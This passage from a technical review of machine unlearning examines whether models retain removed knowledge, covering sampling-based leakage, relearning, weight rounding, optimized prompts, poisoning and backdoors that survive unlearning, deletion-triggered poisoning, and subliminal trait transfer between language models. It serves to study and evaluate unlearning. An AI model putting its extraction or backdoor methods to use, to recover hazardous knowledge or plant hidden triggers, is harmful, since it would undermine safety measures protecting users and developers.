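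On CIFAR-10, RURK reduced recognition of altered images too far. At τ = 0.028, the unlearned model labelled 44% of the altered copies correctly, compared with 75% for the retrained model. Unlearning also moved the model's predictions further from the retrained model's. They differed on 15% of the unaltered forget images, up from 10% before unlearning, and on 48% of the copies altered at τ = 0.028, up from 24%.

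On ImageNet-100, RURK's error on the forget set was 11.6%, far closer to the retrained model's 12.6% than NegGrad+'s 40.7% was. RURK's average gap was 5.26, not much smaller than the original model's 6.32. Part of the gap may come from the retrained models, whose test accuracy was about four points lower than the original models'. Removing the forget set, about 0.5% of the training data, is unlikely to explain that drop.

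Hsu and colleagues also expect a trade-off between RURK and formal guarantees. The certificates for noisy training depend on how smooth the loss is, and a larger τ makes RURK's loss less smooth, which raises ε. They didn't measure this, and the version of RURK they tested has no certificate because it adds no noise to its updates.

Overshooting conflicts with (ε, δ)-indistinguishability more directly. Suppose 75% of retrained models recognise an altered photo of Anna, but only 44% of unlearned models do. Then 25% of retrained models and 56% of unlearned models fail to recognise it, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(56/25), or about 0.8.

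## What do language models still know after unlearning?

A language model can contain a fact without stating it when asked, so researchers have tried many ways to recover what unlearning was supposed to remove. They sample many answers, retrain the model on related facts, round its weights, or search for prompts that bring out the fact. A recovered fact counts as residual knowledge only if a model that never trained on it gives the right answer less often. Several of the best-known results lack that comparison, usually because the facts come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat.

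### Sampling many answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token at each step. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a fact missing from the greedy answer can still appear occasionally.

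If the right answer has probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ = 1%, that is about 63% over 100 attempts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a study accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turned this into a measure:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

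Here $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the $j$-th answer reveals the fact, so leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. If every score is 0 or 1, leak@k equals the formula above, averaged over the questions.

They generate 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of them reveal the fact, the estimated chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is

$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}$$

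The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no leak. With two leaks among the 200 answers and $k$ = 10, the estimated chance of at least one leak is about 10%. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier result than generating ten and keeping the worst.

An average over single answers would miss most of the effect of sampling, because gains on some questions nearly cancel losses on others. After unlearning with NPO, one model answered 19.0% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling. With sampling, it gave the right answer 10.7% of the time on questions it had got wrong with greedy decoding, but its success rate fell from 100% to 62.4% on the questions it had got right.

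If an unlearned model produces one unlikely token of a forgotten answer, it can then produce the rest. One model was meant to forget that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After the pound sign, it gave the digit 4 an average probability of 18%, but after "£45.5", it gave the final 0 an average probability of 86%. These averages seem to come from just two answers out of 500 that revealed the price. Even at that rate, the price would appear at least once in 128 answers about 40% of the time. However, prices often end in 50, so a retrained model might also favour the final 0, and the study doesn't include the retrained model's probabilities.

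The amount of leakage also depends on the sampling settings. A higher temperature makes the token probabilities more even, while top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a top-p of 0.2 leaves only the first. With top-p at 0.2, extra answers revealed almost nothing more about invented authors, even at a high temperature, whereas with top-p at 1, leakage rose steadily.

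### What a retrained model guesses

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then applied several methods to make it forget 20 of them. For comparison, they also tested a model trained without those 20. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows leak@k as a percentage, with temperature and top-p both at 1.

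| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining. RULE is the researchers' own remedy.

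With 128 attempts, the retrained model got 62% of the questions right about people who weren't in its training data, probably by guessing. Some questions ask for an author's gender or genre, and Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 suggests that patterns in the other profiles help with such guesses. If every question had been equally easy to guess, a success rate of 16.9% per attempt would have risen to 95% after 16 attempts. The measured rate was 45%, so some questions must have been easy to guess and others nearly impossible.

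NPO's score of 74.5% is only about 12 points above the retrained model's, but the difference is still evidence of residual knowledge. As a share of the gap between the original and retrained models, this residual knowledge was about 31% with one answer and 47% with 128, so a single answer understated it.

BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model throughout, so its average score shows no sign of residual knowledge, but answers to individual questions may. When asked what one author's books were mainly about, the BLUR-NPO model gave the right answer, leadership, within 128 attempts, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology. One question and one retrained model are too few to rule out luck. Repeating the evaluation 25 times on one model gave standard deviations below 0.7 percentage points, but this measures only the randomness of sampling, and the study doesn't report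 how much scores vary between retrained models.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also summarise how fast leakage grows by fitting

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_k$ is leak@k and a larger $\gamma$ means faster growth. They count a smaller $\gamma$ as better. The fitted values are 0.155 for the retrained model, 0.223 for NPO and 0.006 for RULE. If the aim is never to reveal the facts, RULE is clearly the best. If the aim is to match retraining, it overshoots and ends up further from the target than NPO.

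### News articles and hazardous knowledge

The same study tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on MUSE-News, a benchmark that uses BBC articles. Each answer's score was the share of the correct answer's words that it reproduced in order. As the number of answers increased from one to 128, leak@k rose from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO.

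The table with these scores leaves out the retrained model, although the study's heat maps include it. In all three MUSE examples in the paper, the retrained model also produced the "forgotten" answer within 64 or 128 attempts. One question asked which bus route number would replace 666 on the way to Hel in Poland, and the answer, 669, is easy to guess. Another asked how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut, a figure that other articles may well have mentioned. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of residual knowledge without the retrained model's scores for comparison.

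WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and has no retrained model. The aim is to remove a topic that a model learned in pretraining, whatever documents it came from. Reisizadeh and colleagues used its biology questions on a model that had unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it reads text on the forbidden topic. Accuracy rose as they sampled more answers, but random guessing would also produce a rise, because each question has four options and a guesser has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

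They also had the RMU model write free answers, which another language model graded, and leakage rose there too. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice results, because a random guesser can't find the answer by trying every option. A model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice questions however many answers they sampled. But it often wrote gibberish and, when offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, chose it 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten selectively.

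### Relearning some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to forget may teach it those facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by splitting the facts into two groups. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. If the facts are independent, retraining on the first group can't teach the model the second, but it may undo whatever was hiding both.

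Their definition of complete removal allows for randomness in training. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different, although they may differ by chance. For a question with answer $Y$, original weights $\theta$ and unlearning procedure $U$, this means

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps in predicting another.

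Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and three methods: RMU, gradient difference (another name for GradDiff) and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, retrained on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested on 157 others, repeating this with a second split. Their main measure was the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

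For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, it was at least 88% for every method that kept the model's other abilities largely intact.

The recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 75%, an 88% recovery rate means the unlearned model scores 66%. A random guesser would score 25%, a recovery rate of 33%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model still recovers 82%. Nobody tested a model that had never seen these facts, so the result relies on the argument that the two groups are independent.

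The researchers ran such a test on a set of random names and birth years, which they had added by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen any of them peaked at 31.2% accuracy on the second group after training on the first, so its recovery rate would be at least 31%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers gave recovery rates below 35%, close to what that model could achieve. RMU's recovery rate stayed high, which is good evidence of residual knowledge.

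This finding is the opposite of the main result, and it comes from the only dataset with a proper control. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes facts learned in pretraining.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge that is known to remain. They taught a model birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half, so the unlearned birthdays must still have been in the first half. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35% after unlearning, but retraining on other unlearned birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that unlearning had hidden separately in different parts of a model.

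Other researchers have seen recovery from far less data. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still there, though this experiment also lacked a never-trained model for comparison. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, still lists relearning among the ways to get around current methods and states that there is no reliable way to verify that knowledge is gone.

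### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small number of levels to save memory. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that quantization can bring back forgotten information.

Rounding a model's weights can erase small changes made by unlearning. If the rounding levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.320 to 0.322, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. If weights are spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.002 changes the rounded value of only about 2% of them. Developers often keep such shifts small to protect the model's other abilities, which may leave the rounded model close to a rounded version of the original.

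Rounding has an advantage over relearning as a test because it uses no information about the forget set. If rounding restores a specific fact that nobody could guess, the fact must still have been in the weights. If a model could guess the fact, testers would need to round a retrained model in the same way and compare the two.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can sometimes work out a forgotten fact from others it still has. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that most unlearning methods treat facts as isolated. The researchers instead represent related facts as a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by relationships, and attach a confidence score to each relationship.

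For example, a model may have lost the statement that Maria lives in Lyon but still contain the facts that she works for a certain council and that its staff must live in Lyon. If the model assigns each fact a probability of 90%, and the two are independent, it can infer that she lives in Lyon with a probability of about 81%. Asking only for her home town might not reveal this if unlearning has suppressed the direct answer.

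As with the election winner in the withdrawn article, this is residual knowledge only if retrained models couldn't make the same inference. They couldn't if the model learned about Maria's job only from a document in the forget set.

With ordinary text, it is difficult to decide which knowledge belongs only to the forget set. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues identify two main problems in building audits: the forget and retain sets share knowledge, and test questions written without a system leave unpredictable gaps in coverage.

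### Persuasive prompts

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested four unlearning methods with eight kinds of reworded or manipulative prompt. They report that the prompts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time after unlearning, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning.

The study gives no success rate for a model that never trained on the facts, and there are reasons to think it would be high. The study used 40 TOFU questions about two authors, and its main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which can be guessed from his surname. The automated judge also counted some wrong answers as leaks. A human who checked ten responses disagreed with the judge on three, two of which were false alarms.

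Other responses are harder to explain as guesses. One model repeated almost word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. The missing control would have been easy to add, because the study's standard measure of forgetting already compares each unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. One of the four methods scored 0.999 out of 1 on that measure.

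### Tests that supply the answer

A strong enough prompt can make a model produce text it has never seen. Chen and colleagues showed this with soft tokens, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. A computer adjusts the numbers until the model produces a chosen text. Earlier researchers had used such tests to show that models still contained information that unlearning was meant to remove.

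The comparison with never-trained models undermines that conclusion. For TOFU answers, the average number of soft tokens needed was:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| After unlearning, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The standard deviations were above 3, so the test could have missed small differences. But it can't distinguish a model trained on the authors from one never trained on them, so it gives no evidence about whether unlearning worked.

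Chen and colleagues even made a model produce 150 random characters with a single soft token, and more than 400 with ten. A string of 150 characters drawn from 94 symbols contains about 980 bits of information. In these models, one soft token consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, which is more than enough to encode the whole string.

Prompts made of ordinary tokens hold much less information, but Feng and colleagues argue that even they may supply answers. They examined a test that searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions. The test reached an accuracy of nearly 55%. Giving the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, and a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

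The string could hold the answers, but it may not have done so. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so any other answers in the string must have come from a model that already contained them. To show that a string can take answers from such a model, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it to find a string. Placing that string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary version hadn't trained on the test questions, so residual knowledge of them can't explain the gain. The gain might have come from answers stored in the string, but the string could also have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

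One response is to limit how much information a test puts in. Feng and colleagues recommend a measure by Schwarzschild and colleagues called the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\frac{\text{number of tokens in the text}}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

If a ten-token prompt produces a 60-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 6, and the prompt is unlikely to contain the whole passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the ratio for Harry Potter material stayed the same after a well-known attempt to make a model forget the books. But a high ratio doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can count from 1 to 100 after a very short prompt. This measure therefore also needs a comparison with a model that never trained on the text.

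### Wording and format

Results can change even when nobody is trying to trick the model. According to Feng and colleagues, Thaker and colleagues found that unlearning methods overfit to the particular forget and retain sets in a benchmark, and that harmless changes to the questions significantly altered the results. A method could therefore pass a benchmark by suppressing answers to one phrasing of a question.

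The error can also go the other way. In the WMDP test with optimised strings, the unlearned model almost regained its original accuracy when testers looked only at which answer letter it rated most probable. The same strings helped very little when the model had to write out its answer. Testers who used only one of these formats would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model could still use the knowledge, depending on which they chose.

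Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with a version of Llama 2 that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. In chat format, it revealed all the removed information when they reworded the questions by hand. The average number of soft tokens needed to get the same answers ranged from 4.1 to 6.5, depending only on the prompt's layout. On TOFU, the largest difference between a model that had never trained on the authors and one that had unlearned them was about 0.3.

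## Do biases survive the removal of the data that caused them?

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on past decisions and then finds that one manager marked down everyone from a certain town. It uses an unlearning method to remove the influence of that manager's decisions, but the model still gives those applicants low scores. If models retrained without the decisions score those applicants fairly, the bias is residual knowledge. If other managers had the same prejudice, the remaining data will make retrained models biased too. The unlearning method could also have created a new bias, for instance by making the model less accurate for everyone from small towns.

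### Planting a bias on purpose

It is usually hard to know how an ordinary training example affected a model. Poisoned data is easier to study because the person who planted it knows what effect to look for, and a model retrained without it shouldn't show that effect. Yoon and colleagues add that poison is meant to change a model's behaviour, so an unlearning method can't pass a poisoning test just by stopping the model from repeating particular outputs.

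Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, typically poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. They then gave each unlearning method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested eight methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and most of them on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. There were four kinds of poison:

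- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all test images.
- Targeted poison makes the classifier mislabel one chosen image.
- Backdoor poison makes the language model misjudge reviews that contain a trigger word, in this case "Disney".
- Gaussian poison adds random noise to training images. It barely affects accuracy but leaves a trace that researchers can measure.

For Gaussian poison, the researchers keep a copy of the noise pattern $\xi$ that they added to each image. After training, they calculate $g$, the direction in which changing the clean image's pixels would raise the loss fastest, and compare the two:

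$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, these scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the seed. The test therefore needs no retrained models for comparison, and run-to-run variation can't be mistaken for leftover influence.

In one experiment with 750 poisoned images, the average score was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 from zero after noisy gradient descent (NGD), so about two thirds of the shift remained. Chance would typically shift an average over 750 images by only about 0.04.

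Pawelczyk and colleagues also set a threshold that flags 1% of noise patterns the model never trained on, and measured the share of planted patterns it flags. After exact unlearning, that share should also be 1%.

| Method | Planted patterns flagged | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | not given |
| Further training on the retain set | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last three layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
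| Retraining only the last three layers | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NGD | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Full retraining | 1.0% (expected) | 89.9% |

The first three methods kept the model accurate but removed almost none of the trace. Gradient ascent removed more than half of the excess but ruined the model. The counts are small (2.8% of 750 images is 21), though the researchers typically averaged over eight runs. Most methods had done well on a standard membership inference test, but according to Pawelczyk and colleagues, that test doesn't reliably detect such traces.

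Indiscriminate poison was easier to counter. With 1,250 poisoned images, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. Further training on the retain set raised it to 86.7%, repairing about 87% of the damage. The paper states that SCRUB completely fails against this poison, but in its results SCRUB raised accuracy to 84.2%, repairing about 74% of the damage. Updating only the last three layers made the model less accurate than it was before unlearning.

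No method fully removed the targeted or backdoor poison. But the targeted attack is an unreliable test because it worked on only about 30% of the chosen images, and the rest can't show whether unlearning succeeded.

### Why further training can leave poison in place

A model with two weights shows how the effect of a poisoned example can survive any amount of training on clean data. The model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Every clean example has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1, and the poisoned example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 5. Training on both gives the weights (1, 4).

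Further training on the clean examples changes nothing, because the model already predicts them perfectly and $x_2$ is always 0 in them. The model still outputs 5 whenever the trigger appears. In a retrained model, $w_2$ stays at its small random starting value, so the output when the trigger appears is close to 1.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear model with 1,000 weights, where the updates from clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to remove the poison. In another experiment, removing 384 poisoned examples required a much larger change to the weights than removing 384 ordinary ones. Poison designed to do damage is therefore a hard test, and a method that fails it might still handle an ordinary deletion request. But most methods also left much of the trace of the Gaussian noise, which was random and not designed to do damage.

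Later experiments have had some success. In *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), a trigger tested on CIFAR-10 worked 100% of the time before unlearning and never in a clean comparison model. With 2% of the data corrupted, two unlearning methods, Potion and CUTS, cut the trigger's success rate to about 2%. With 10% corrupted, both still suppressed the trigger, but the model's accuracy fell from about 96% to 78% with CUTS and to 18% with Potion. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, finds that success varies considerably with the type of attack.

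### When retraining would keep the bias

A developer rarely has a complete list of the poisoned examples. If an attacker planted 100 and the developer finds 60, a model retrained without those 60 still learns from the other 40 and may still respond to the trigger. The developer wants to remove an effect whose causes are partly unknown, so matching a retrained model is the wrong goal. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes this problem, which Goel and colleagues named corrective unlearning, and notes that existing methods quickly get worse when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data.

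Deleting data can even trigger a poisoning attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a set of training examples that together have very little effect on the model. The attacker then requests the deletion of some of them, and the harmful effect of the rest appears. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model retrained on the remaining data would learn the same harmful behaviour.

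### Accuracy gaps between groups

Removing data can also change how a model treats different groups of people. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, measure unfairness by comparing the two groups' error rates:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \bigl|\Pr(h=1 \mid a, y) - \Pr(h=1 \mid b, y)\bigr|$$

Here $h$ is the model's decision, $y$ is the correct one, and $a$ and $b$ are the groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the people in group $a$ who would repay a loan and 60% of those in group $b$. Among people who wouldn't repay, it approves 20% in group $a$ and 10% in group $b$. The gaps between the groups are 0.20 and 0.10, so the measure is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15.

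Developers can reduce such gaps by adding a penalty to the loss, but this complicates unlearning. Oesterling and colleagues use a penalty that compares every person in one group with every person in the other who has the same correct answer. If someone in group $a$ asks for deletion and 500 people in group $b$ have the same correct answer, 500 comparisons disappear. Standard certified methods can't handle this penalty because they assume that the loss is a sum of terms, one for each person. Oesterling and colleagues derived a Newton step that accounts for the missing comparisons, then added noise to get an (ε, δ) guarantee. They report that the resulting model stayed close to a retrained one in accuracy and fairness, whether the deleted people came from the minority, the majority or both. The method only works for convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

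*Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports that deleting data from a disadvantaged group introduced more bias than deleting the same share from an advantaged one. Retraining without the deleted data might also introduce some of this bias, since the retrained model would have less data about the group.

In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) report a much larger shift between groups. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to label photos of celebrities as young women, young men, old women or old men. To make one version of CLIP "forget" young women, they removed that label's text from the comparison. Accuracy on young women fell from 99% to 0%, while accuracy on old women rose by 71 percentage points, to about 97%. Accuracy on men barely changed.

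The likely explanation is that CLIP had been labelling most old women as young women and could no longer do so. Its internal representations of the two labels are also very similar. Haruna and colleagues call the shift a redistribution of bias, but they removed no training data and had no retrained model to compare with. Their result shows a risk of suppressing a category, but it isn't evidence of residual knowledge.

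How fairly a model treats different groups also varies by chance. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) finds that the order of the training data has a dominant effect on this fairness, because predictions about under-represented groups are less certain. The most recent updates have an especially large effect, so an unlearning method that ends with a little further training could change the gap between groups simply because of which examples came last.

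Suppose that, across training runs, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for a minority group and 0.5 for the majority. If the two accuracies vary independently, the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the difference between two models' gaps has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. A gap that is 3 points wider after unlearning than in a single retrained model is therefore weak evidence of harm.

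### Traces that outlive retraining

A model retrained from scratch can still carry information from the forget set if the developer used that data to prepare other training inputs. Every retrained model would then carry the same trace, so the trace wouldn't count as residual knowledge unless retraining were defined to include redoing that preparation.

A bias can survive, for example, in the choice of training settings. Developers often use cross-validation, which holds out some of the data, trains on the rest, and picks the settings that predict the held-out part best. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) shows that a setting chosen this way can depend on a deleted record. Suppose a dataset has ten values, nine of them −0.1 and one 10, and a developer must choose between predicting the average of the training values and always predicting 0. Holding out each value in turn gives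 a total squared error of about 113 for the average and 100 for zero, so the developer picks zero. Without the 10, the average would have been the better rule and would have predicted −0.1, but a developer who deletes the 10 and keeps the old rule still predicts 0.

Usually, little information leaks this way. A choice among eight settings can reveal at most three bits about the whole dataset, but labels produced by the original model can reveal far more.

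Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a "teacher" network to memorise examples randomly labelled with one of three categories. They then trained "student" networks on 60% of those examples and tested them on the other 40%. The students got about 30% right when trained on ordinary labels, no better than guessing, and about 50% when trained on soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every category. The labels were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and the extra correct answers must have come from the teacher's memory of examples the students had never seen.

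This can happen because precise outputs reveal how the teacher calculates them. If a teacher computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are its two weights, and a student that learns them can reproduce every other answer. Behrens and Zdeborová found that the leak depends strongly on temperature. In a test on modular arithmetic, some students recovered all the held-out examples at a high temperature, but at a very low temperature their performance no longer depended on the teacher.

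They didn't study unlearning, but a company that deletes Anna's photo and retrains on soft labels from the original model could pass on some of what that model had learned from the photo. SCRUB trains the new model to imitate the original on the retain set, so it might have the same problem.

A pretrained base model that trained on Anna's photo also keeps its influence if the company repeats only the fine-tuning.

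Deletion requests can also reveal information about a deleted record. If a model's behaviour towards Anna prompts ten other people to withdraw their data, the absence of their records from the retain set depends on hers. *Forget Unlearning* argues that even retraining therefore doesn't guarantee a deleted record's privacy.

### Subliminal learning

Training on text from the original model can pass on its traits, even if the text seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, in work that wasn't about unlearning, and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the results. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes showed a preference for them too.

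The effect was strongest when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. Suppose the student has the base model's weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training text change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and one gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

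$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. This argument covers only a single step from shared starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the shared starting point is necessary. They trained small language models, the students, on number sequences from teacher models that had been given a favourite animal. They then measured how often a student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student, which had trained on numbers from models with no planted preference.

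| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of the students in the bottom row above every control, so some transfer took place even between models with different starting weights and data order, though it was usually tiny.

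Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. In some of their models, the frequency of each number carried much of the preference. Random sequences with the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would miss this signal.

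A model retrained from scratch with a new seed has different starting weights and sees its data in a different order. If its training data included text generated by the original model, the new seed would probably weaken any subliminal transfer but might not prevent it.

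## What reduces residual knowledge in practice?

Methods for reducing residual knowledge differ mainly in how much training they repeat. They range from training the finished model a little further to retraining from scratch on filtered data.

### Further training on retained data

A model can forget an example simply by training on others for long enough. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) measured how long this takes. The researchers planted examples in a model's training data, continued training without them, and repeatedly tested how well a privacy attack could detect or guess them.

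- In an ImageNet classifier that had trained on each planted image ten times, it took ten more passes over the data for the attack's precision to fall to about 65%. Precision here is the share of the attack's positive guesses that are right, and chance would give 50%.
- In a speech recogniser, planted examples that had each appeared 20 times became about 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 further steps.
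- In a language model with 110 million weights, random strings faded to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps.

Repeated and difficult examples took longer to fade. On ImageNet, the attack was more precise 20,000 steps after the model had seen an example ten times than 200 steps after it had seen one once. Examples planted just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also faded more slowly, because every later step was smaller. Training runs often end at a low learning rate, so a developer who continues training at that rate may have to wait a long time for examples to fade.

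Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this fading depends on randomness, and they prove it for a simple task, estimating an average by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same point. The first step of one uses an example $v$, and the first step of the other uses its opposite, $-v$. Both then continue with random examples from a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$. After $k$ further steps, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two distributions of results is at most

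$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

If $v$ is 3 and the random examples have a standard deviation of 1, the bound at order 2 is 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.036 after 1,000. Each step shrinks the effect of $v$, and the random examples add scatter that hides what remains.

This works only against people who don't know the random choices. Someone who knows the full training set and the order of the minibatches can repeat the training run with and without an example and see which result matches the model. In a test on small pictures of clothing, this attack was right 97% of the time about examples from the fifth pass, even after 95 more passes. A developer who keeps the log needed for masked replay is therefore also keeping the information someone would need to carry out this attack.

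An example can also have an effect that later data never reverses. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a fixed number of groups. The data formed three clusters but the algorithm could make only two groups, and a single outlier determined which neighbour the middle cluster joined. Adding more data didn't change the grouping, and an attacker could detect the outlier with 97% accuracy.

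Neural networks have a similar problem when they already fit the retained data, as with the backdoor in the two-weight model. This probably explains why the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Hsu and colleagues still recognised every forget image after further training. Graves and colleagues also found further training too slow, though on small datasets. Even when an example seems to fade, a stronger attack might still detect it.

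### Pushing the model away from the forget set

A more direct approach raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Sometimes the model's parameters hardly change, or they drift back to the original solution. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, explain this using the curvature of the loss around that solution.

Take a single direction in which the weights can move. Let $h_R$ and $h_F$ be the curvature of the loss on the retain and forget sets in that direction, and let $a$ be the weight that the method gives to forgetting. On average, each step multiplies the distance from the old solution by

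$$1 - \eta\,\bigl[(1-a)\,h_R - a\,h_F\bigr]$$

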